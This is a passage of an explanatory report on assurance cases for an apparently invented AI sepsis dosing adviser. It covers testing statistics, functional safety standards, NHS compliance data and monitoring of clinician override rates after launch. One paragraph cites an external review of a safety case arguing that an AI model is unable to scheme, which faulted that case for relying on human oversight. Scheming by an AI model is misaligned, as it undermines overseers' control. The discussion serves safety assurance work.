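| Above 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The simulation by Festor and colleagues included 76 trials with unsafe advice. Even if the physicians had stopped the unsafe advice every time, the result would only have shown that the miss rate was below about 4%.

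### What fifteen users can show

In a human factors validation test, representative users try out the finished device. The FDA calls 15 people a practical minimum for such a test. If 15 nurses each cancel one order and none makes a mistake, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 18%. With one mistake, it rises to 28%.

The FDA chose 15 participants for finding faults in the user interface. It cites a 2003 experiment in which 60 people used the same software. The researcher drew samples of different sizes from their results, 100 of each size. Samples of 15 people revealed at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average, while some samples of five revealed only 55%. A test with 15 people can therefore reveal that a cancel button is confusing without showing how often nurses will press the wrong button. The FDA describes this testing as mainly qualitative and does not intend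 it to measure error rates or check them against a numerical limit.

The current edition of the FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), dates from August. The consultancy Research Collective lists the three changes the FDA made, and none concerns sample size. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the agency's core expectations for validation testing as unchanged.

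### Three hundred trials by the same fifteen nurses

Giving each of the 15 nurses 20 trials produces 300 trials, but these can be much weaker evidence than 300 trials on different nurses. If the trials were independent, 300 without a miss would suggest a miss rate below 1%. Suppose, however, that one nurse in ten confirms every order unread and the others never miss an error. The true miss rate is then 10%, but there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that a random group of 15 includes none of the careless nurses and gets a perfect result. In this extreme case, the 300 trials provide no more evidence than one trial per nurse.

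Real nurses differ less sharply, and statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 62 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 5%. The hospital cannot estimate *ρ* from a test in which nobody misses anything.

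A unit could test every nurse it employs, so the result would not depend on which nurses it chose. The result would still depend on the choice of patients, because 300 trials based on six simulated patients reveal little about how the nurses would respond to a seventh.

At the adviser's rate of two or three unsafe recommendations a night, collecting 299 of them would take about 125 simulated nights. Planting more errors per night would shorten the test but probably make staff more watchful, so the measured miss rate would be too low.

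### When the adviser or the staff change

At one simulated shift a day, 125 shifts take four months. If the manufacturer retrains the model every three months, the results will mix staff responses to two models. The new model may make different errors, and the old trials don't directly show whether staff would notice them. A redesigned screen or a cut in night staffing would also weaken the evidence. The earlier results may still be useful, but the formula cannot show that they apply after such changes, so the hospital has to argue that they do.

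When a manufacturer modifies a device, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer's risk analysis cover everything the change affects, directly or indirectly. Any new user testing can be limited to those parts. This works well for a change such as a moved button. Retraining the AI could affect every recommendation it makes, so it is much harder to determine which trials don't need repeating.

Clinicians' miss rate can change even if the equipment stays the same. The FDA advises testers to leave a gap between training and testing because people forget what they have learned. An hour is sometimes enough, but a miss rate measured later on the day of training may not hold six months later.

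The electronic controls are easier to retest. A hospital could run 3,000 automated cancellations overnight after each software update, but it could not ask nurses to perform that many. The software part of the IEC 61508 revision (IEC, 2026) adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before.

### Random and systematic failure

Even 3,000 successful cancellations may not show how often the cancel function will fail. Some failures are random. Pump valves, for example, wear out at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate a failure rate by counting the failures among thousands of identical valves. Software doesn't wear out, but it can fail systematically, which means it fails every time certain conditions arise. If the order queue loses a cancellation whenever two commands arrive in the same hundredth of a second, the failure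 rate depends on how often commands arrive that close together. Likewise, a disconnected pump that carries out its last stored order could do so every day on a unit with poor wireless coverage.

Some researchers accept this and treat the conditions as the random element. They run the software on a random sample of realistic situations and count the failures. The statistics are sound as long as the sample matches actual use, which is hard to ensure for rare situations.

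IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The draft still allows a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements to claim that a protective function meets its numerical target. The manufacturer can therefore claim a failure rate partly because it followed the right process, without measuring how often its software fails.

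### How medical device standards handle a missing probability

If manufacturers cannot estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971:2019 requires them to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk. Emergo by UL names this edition among the standards the FDA aligned its guidance with in August 2026.

Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software development, as amended in 2015, manufacturers assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. They then consider whether risk controls outside the software make the remaining risk acceptable. If so, the software goes into class A, which has the lightest development requirements. If not, it goes into class B when the possible injury is not serious, or class C when it could be serious or fatal.

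This avoids guessing a failure rate for the software but may lead to guessing one for the clinician. The outside controls can include clinical procedures, so the adviser's manufacturer could argue that the software belongs in a lower class because a nurse checks every dose. Anyone reviewing that decision should ask how often nurses catch the errors, because the classification depends on it.

The assumed probability of 1 is a rule for classifying software, not a prediction. The retrained AI Clinician made unsafe recommendations at about 2% of decision points. Developers can often measure this kind of error rate for a machine learning model using past patients' records, but they can't measure the effect of a coding fault that those records never trigger.

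### The limits described in 1993

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is one of two classic papers from 1993 on what testing cannot show. It examined claims of extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they wrote it in response to the requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

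Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence:

- reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as developers fix faults;
- models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts;
- informal arguments from good engineering practice.

They found that each has limits. Combining them supports stronger claims than any one alone, but no claim close to one failure in a billion hours. They also showed that if an assessor starts with no particular view of the failure rate and a system runs for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. By the same reasoning, a unit whose staff have just caught 300 planted errors in a row has roughly an even chance of catching the next 300 without a miss.

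Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, reached a similar conclusion and extended it to fault-tolerant software, which can run several separately written versions of a program so that the others can outvote one that fails. Engineers can't calculate the benefit without knowing how often the versions fail together, and measuring that takes the same impractical amount of testing.

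*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments concern failure rates far lower than anyone would claim for a nurse. Testing a claim that clinicians miss between 1 in 3 and 1 in 100 unsafe recommendations takes a manageable number of trials. It is harder to make the trials resemble real work and to finish them before something changes. The 1993 limits matter more if a manufacturer claims an extremely low failure rate for the order queue or the pump software.

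### The ExamAI proposal

Adler and Klaes considered extending safety integrity levels to machine learning in their work on industrial machinery for ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. IEC 61508 has tables of the development measures software needs at each level, so a committee could write new tables for machine learning.

Typical machine-learning error rates are too high for the strictest targets, but Adler and Klaes also criticize the existing tables for not stating explicitly how effective their measures are. Without that information, nobody could show that a new measure for AI was as good as an older one at the same level.

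They propose an assurance case instead. The developer would argue that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and that other parts of the system limit the consequences of the model's errors as far as reasonably practicable. The developer would then argue that the model itself is sufficiently safe, because its critical failures are as unlikely as reasonably practicable and their remaining probability meets a target.

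The proposal therefore still includes a numerical target, and the developer needs tests to show that the model meets it. The advantage is that the developer has to explain why the chosen measures and tests are enough for this system. For the sepsis adviser, the hospital would also have to ask whether a simple written protocol could set the doses just as well, before considering whether nurses can override the model.

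Adler and Klaes discussed the idea at a workshop with representatives of industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The discussions raised several problems. Different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, suppliers may not want to share confidential details, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. A checklist can also be quicker and cheaper. Hospitals would probably struggle even more than machinery manufacturers with the shortage of experts.

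### What measurement can still do

Measuring is still worthwhile, because an assurance case without numbers can make a weak claim look well supported. For example, physicians in a quiet simulation let through 17% of extreme doses, and without that figure the claim that "clinicians will catch dangerous doses" sounds convincing.

Testing can also compare the adviser and its clinicians with unaided care, which doesn't require proof of a very low failure rate. Suppose 2.2% of doses are hazardous without the adviser, and the hospital wants to know whether using it halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 2,100 dosing decisions with the adviser and 2,100 without it, by a standard calculation. Ten patients need 240 hourly decisions a day, so each half of the comparison would take about nine days if the decisions were independent. Decisions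 about the same patient are closely related, so the comparison would take longer, but it is still feasible.

A hospital can estimate a moderate miss rate by planting test cases in everyday work, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The adviser could occasionally show a wrong dose, block the order if a nurse confirmed it, and tell her straight away. If 40 nurses each saw two planted errors a month, the unit would have 300 results in about four months. If the nurses missed 45, the miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 19%. Even before widening that interval to account for repeated trials by the same nurses, the results would support a risk reduction factor of about 5, not 10.

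Planting errors on a working unit can put patients at risk. The block could fail, so a hospital should first show in simulation that it works. A nurse dealing with a false dose also has less time for a real patient. Staff who know about the planted errors may check more carefully, which is good for patients, but the measured rate would then apply only while the hospital kept planting errors.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes better use of small tests by combining them with other evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates them as results come in, but so many starting probabilities are hard to justify. Researchers at City University London, including Littlewood and Strigini, developed a version in which the assessor states only a partial belief. The method uses the least favourable set of starting probabilities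 that fits that belief.

To illustrate, a design review of the cancel function leaves an assessor 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. The hospital wants to claim that it fails at most once in 100. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100. After *n* cancellations without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the hospital's claim is therefore at least:

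(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

Starting from the assessor's 90% confidence after the design review, this method reaches 95% confidence after 76 cancellations, whereas testing alone needs 299. The two kinds of 95% differ slightly in meaning. If the review had left the assessor only 50% confident, the method would need 296 cancellations, so the review would have saved almost no testing. The method still needs independent, realistic trials. Somebody also has to justify the 90% starting confidence, and an assurance case is a good place to do that.

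### New standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, described an earlier draft. It noted that deep-learning systems are too complex to describe in full and are therefore difficult to evaluate fully. The draft included a method for AI systems that existing functional safety standards do not suit.

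ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from DIN, Germany's standards institute, Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. A dose limit in the sepsis adviser's pump would belong to the last category. DIN lists Part 1 as planned, and ISO/IEC closed a voting and comment period on Part 3, which contains examples, in April 2026.

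The revision of IEC 61508 will depend partly on that work. The IEC draft from 2025 places AI software in three classes, which TR 5469 explains:

- Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. The draft applies to it in the ordinary way.
- Class II is AI that those standards do not fully cover but for which suitable additional methods exist. The draft applies to it together with the requirements in TS 22440.
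- Class III is AI for which nobody can yet identify sufficient methods. The draft does not extend to this software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force. IEC registered the final text of the new Part 2 in May 2026, and IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

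The revised standard may also make it easier to combine numerical targets with assurance cases. A note in the IEC draft allows a safety case to be used to show that a system meets the requirements. Another note says that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but that the document does not consider the related human-factors requirements in detail. A hospital could use the standard for the order queue and the pump, but it would need other guidance on the nurse's role.

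## When should an assurance case be believed, and for how long?

The people who write the sepsis adviser's assurance case will probably want the unit to use the adviser. The manufacturer has a product to sell, and the hospital may already have paid for it. A reader therefore has to judge both the evidence and the writers' choices, such as which errors they planted in the simulated shifts and which nights they observed. Even an honest case describes the unit only at the time of writing, and the software, staff and patients will all change.

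### Authors who set out to prove safety

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Even an honest person who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear results favourably. In the illustration, an author might test nurses only with tenfold errors, see them catch every one, and never think of trying a twofold error.

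Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe, and an independent reviewer is better placed to do that than the author. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. One of their three counter-arguments was that the safety case relied on human oversight without justification.

Reviewers should also work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before they read the author's analysis, or they may notice only the hazards the author noticed. Nurses from another hospital could list the ways they expect the adviser's override to fail, then compare their list with the unit's hazard table. A reviewer who reports to the manager who bought the adviser isn't very independent, even if she works in a different department.

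### When the case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as a paper exercise. They left many hazards open or unclassified. He also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident, so he was criticising how the contractors did the work more than the idea of a safety case.

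*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a distinction that helps explain how this happens. In a risk-based argument, the author shows that people have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them. In a compliance-based approach, people assume a technology is safe if it meets certain standards. A safety case should be a risk-based argument, but an author who only needs a finished document for the file can easily treat it as a compliance task.

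Recording defeaters makes this harder, because the author has to state what happened to each one. In the illustration, one defeater is that a disconnected pump carries out its last stored order. Its entry might list the test that confirmed the fault, the new pump setting, and the person who checked that the setting works.

A list of defeaters can become paperwork too if the author includes only doubts that are easy to answer. A reviewer could ask which entries led the hospital to change the design, the staffing or the wording of a claim. If none did, the author may not have looked very hard for serious doubts.

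### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to build and examine assurance cases. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which Barrett and colleagues explain as having no credible doubts left that could change the conclusion. The people writing a case have to justify each step of the argument and search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Any remaining doubt needs a risk assessment, and the people responsible have to accept that risk openly.

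The invented adviser's case would not pass this test. Its justification is that an unsafe recommendation can still end in serious harm if any of the five conditions is missing. This makes each condition necessary, but the argument requires the five together to be sufficient. A nurse may recognise a dangerous dose, have the time and authority to reject it, and still confirm it because a colleague persuades her to. Something similar happened to two physicians in the simulation by Festor and colleagues. The top claim still holds, but only because it is worded as what a clinician "can" prevent. The hospital should add a claim that clinicians act on the errors they recognise, and support it with records of what they confirmed during simulated shifts.

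In Assurance 2.0, the reviewer also weighs evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A demonstration of the cancel button on a working network will almost certainly succeed whether or not the button would work during a network fault, so it is nearly worthless as evidence about faults. Suppose instead that testers cut the network during a cancellation, and the reviewer thinks a sound design would pass 95% of the time and a flawed one 20%. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely with a sound design, so a reviewer who was 50% confident in the design before the test should be about 83% confident after a pass.

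The 20% is a guess, and a different guess would change the answer. Two members of Barrett's team who weighed evidence this way found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence closely, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful. They reported their judgements in words such as "weak" and "moderate".

Hospitals with a poor override can produce a signed assurance case almost as easily as hospitals with a good one. The signature is therefore weak evidence that the override works, and the reader has to look at the tests.

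### Do assurance cases make anything safer?

Little research shows that safety cases reduce accidents. Industries that adopted them often changed their regulation, engineering and management at the same time, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes. Major accidents are also too rare for researchers to compare companies.

Assurance 2.0 does not fill this gap. It may well produce better arguments, but Bloomfield was himself a member of the 2026 review team that found it useful. Better arguments would also still need to reduce injuries. Hospitals might be a good place to test whether they do, because they use so many systems. A health service could introduce independent review in some hospitals before others, and compare how many serious faults each group found before launch and how many reached patients.

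Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to use assurance cases because they make reasoning easier to check, but not to treat having one as a safety measure in itself.

### How clinical safety cases work in England

In focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025, manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers concluded that no other existing standard could replace DCB0129 and DCB0160. But they wanted stronger monitoring after launch, more guidance on resources, and stricter requirements for high-risk systems, with more flexibility elsewhere. They also identified a gap in how the standards cover modern development practices. Many suppliers now change small parts of a system continuously instead of delivering it in one piece, so a safety case written for one version soon goes out of date.

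These are informed opinions, but they come from people who work with the standards, including safety officers whose role the standards created. The published findings are also about the standards, not the quality of the cases people write under them.

There is better evidence on whether the cases exist at all. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and received usable compliance data on 9,292 deployments of digital tools. Only 17.3% had safety case reports from both the manufacturer and the organisation, and about 70% had neither. In a typical NHS trust, about a quarter of the tools had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance for every tool, and the largest of them used 50 tools.

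The data covers digital tools of all kinds, not just AI, and organisations counted them differently. One trust reported 1,115 tools and others reported three. Neither a missing report nor a long record without known problems proves whether a tool is safe. Oskrochi and colleagues cite QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator in which a coding fault went undiscovered or uncorrected for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. One organisation told them that it reviewed older systems only during further development or after a serious incident.

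The researchers did not assess the quality of the reports, but they warn that some organisations fill in a template with few changes, adopt another organisation's case without adapting it, or fail to update a case after the system changes. If a hospital copied another hospital's case for the sepsis adviser, its claims would be about the other hospital's pumps and night staff.

Clinical safety officers could catch this, but Oskrochi and colleagues say they typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training and often have to challenge senior decision-makers. The standards also do not define what makes a safety case good or provide a way to audit one.

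Independent review on the scale of Barrett's would be too much work for most tools. Barrett's review took six people about four person-months. The median trust in the survey used 49 tools, so reviewing them all this way would take about 16 person-years. This supports the focus groups' request for stricter requirements only where the risk is high. Oskrochi and colleagues also propose a central database of manufacturers' reports, preferably public, and ways for trusts to share their own assessments. One thorough review of the adviser's software could then serve every hospital that buys it, but each hospital would still have to examine its own equipment and staff.

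### Keeping the claim true after launch

Habli and colleagues argue that most safety cases are too static for clinical AI. Medical practice changes, as it did when doctors treating sepsis moved away from fluids and towards vasopressors. The AI also changes how people work, which can invalidate the assumptions in its safety case. Habli and colleagues want hospitals to collect data on how clinicians and patients adapt to the system, and to update the risks as they learn from actual use.

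Many hospitals do not seem to be doing this yet. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review focused on the United States, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, claims that a review of 12 studies found none that reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. The article does not name the review, its authors or its journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as oversight. The claim should carry no weight in an assurance case. Even if it is accurate, the researchers may not have described what the hospitals did after launch.

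### What an override rate can show

The override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians override, is an obvious thing to monitor because the software can log much of it automatically. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends logging overrides and checking them for patterns. But there is little to compare the results with. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

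Neither figure is good or bad in itself, because the rate mixes together three quantities:

override rate = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Here *u* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, *s* is the share of unsafe recommendations that clinicians override, and *f* is the share of safe ones they override. The table starts from an error rate of 2% and the rates at which physicians stopped advice in the simulation by Festor and colleagues. The later figures are invented.

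| Illustration | Unsafe advice (*u*) | Unsafe advice overridden (*s*) | Safe advice overridden (*f*) | Override rate | Unsafe doses let through per 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2% | 83% | 29% | 30.1% | 34 |
| Later, if the advice has improved | 1% | 83% | 19% | 19.6% | 17 |
| Later, if staff check less carefully | 2% | 50% | 19% | 19.6% | 100 |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both later rows, but patients receive half as many unsafe doses as at launch in one row and nearly three times as many in the other.

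A steady override rate isn't much more reassuring. At launch, overrides of unsafe advice account for only 1.7 percentage points of the 30.1% rate. If staff stopped catching unsafe advice altogether and nothing else changed, the rate would fall to 28.4%. The ten-bed unit receives 1,680 recommendations a week, and chance alone could move its weekly rate by about two points in either direction, so that fall could be mistaken for normal variation.

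A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. A rise might mean that the adviser's data feed has a fault, that the unit's patients are sicker, or that new doctors prefer different doses.

### Case reviews and planted errors

Planted errors measure *s* directly. If the override rate falls but nurses catch as many planted errors as before, better advice is the more likely explanation. If they catch fewer, they are probably checking less. The test only works for errors similar to the planted ones, so the hospital should update the planted errors when the adviser starts making new kinds of mistake.

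In a case review, experienced clinicians look back at individual decisions and judge whether the advice was safe and whether the clinician responded correctly. They have to include accepted recommendations, since that is where the missed errors are, but a small random sample will find few of them. With the launch figures, about one accepted recommendation in 200 is unsafe, so a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. Reviewers could start with accepted doses that someone reversed within a few hours, or cases where the patient's blood pressure left its target range after an accepted dose. They should also judge the advice before learning what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable dose look careless.

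Disagreements between clinicians and software are another useful source of evidence. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one NHS trust studied these disagreements while introducing a fracture-detection system, then used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

Hospitals have little guidance on which results should worry them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, about two-thirds of them opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulation studies. Only one was a guideline, and it offered limited advice on what to measure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that researchers still need to clarify which measurements should trigger action and how to measure over-reliance.

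A hospital therefore has to choose its own limits and defend them in the assurance case. The invented unit might investigate if nurses catch fewer than 75% of planted errors in a quarter. If it plants 240 errors a quarter and nurses still catch 83% on average, the quarterly rate would rarely fall below 75% by chance.

### Events that should reopen the case

Monitoring may reveal a problem only after it has affected patients. But the hospital knows about many changes in advance and can check the relevant claims before those changes take effect. The table lists events for the invented unit and the claims each one puts in doubt.

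| Event | What to recheck first | Reason (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer updates or retrains the model | Clinicians recognise unsafe advice (G2) | The new model's errors may be harder to notice. |
| The hospital changes its pumps, order queue or network | Controls prevail (G1) | A pump may carry out an order that a nurse has cancelled. |
| New users start, such as agency nurses or a second ward | Recognition (G2), time and authority (G3) | The earlier tests involved other people. |
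| The hospital cuts night staffing | Time and authority (G3) | Nurses have more patients to check. |
| Experienced clinicians leave | Care is safe without the advice (G4) | Their replacements may rarely have set a dose unaided. |
| The unit admits new kinds of patient, or treatment guidelines change | The hazard log, then recognition (G2) | The log may omit hazards that matter for these patients. |
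| An incident, near miss or new defeater comes to light, here or at another hospital | The claim that it contradicts | The same fault may exist on this unit. |
| The adviser starts changing doses without confirmation | The whole case | The top claim assumes that a clinician confirms each order. |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends renewed validation after any material update to a model. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden have developed a framework, AEGIS, to help decide whether to accept an update, according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. Its users can approve a new version, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can indicate that the version already in use needs a closer look.

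Checking the model alone is not enough to support the override claim. Suppose retraining cuts the model's unsafe recommendations from 200 in every 10,000 to 120, but the remaining errors are more plausible and staff miss 40% of them instead of 17%. The number of unsafe recommendations that staff miss then rises from 34 to 48, even though the new model is more accurate.

Moving from advice to automatic action is a much larger change. Tests of how often nurses reject a draft order provide little evidence about whether they would notice that a pump had already changed a dose. The hospital would need a new top claim and new tests, and should limit the system to advice until it has both.

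The case should have an expiry date as well as a list of triggers, because some changes are too gradual to count as events. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, for example because the patients or the incoming data have changed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why, and they think the case they examined should have explained what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A one-year limit might be reasonable for the invented adviser if its software rarely changes, but too long if the manufacturer retrains it every three months.

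The hospital also needs to decide in advance what to do with the adviser while a claim is in doubt. If a cancelled order has reached a pump, the unit should suspend the adviser at once. If a few agency nurses have joined, it could keep using the adviser and have experienced colleagues confirm the new nurses' orders for the first few shifts. After a faulty update, the unit could return to the previous version, for which it already has evidence, if the manufacturer still supports it. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends a named owner for each AI tool. On the invented unit, that person would make these decisions and would need the authority to suspend the adviser when its assurance case expires, even if it seems to be working well.
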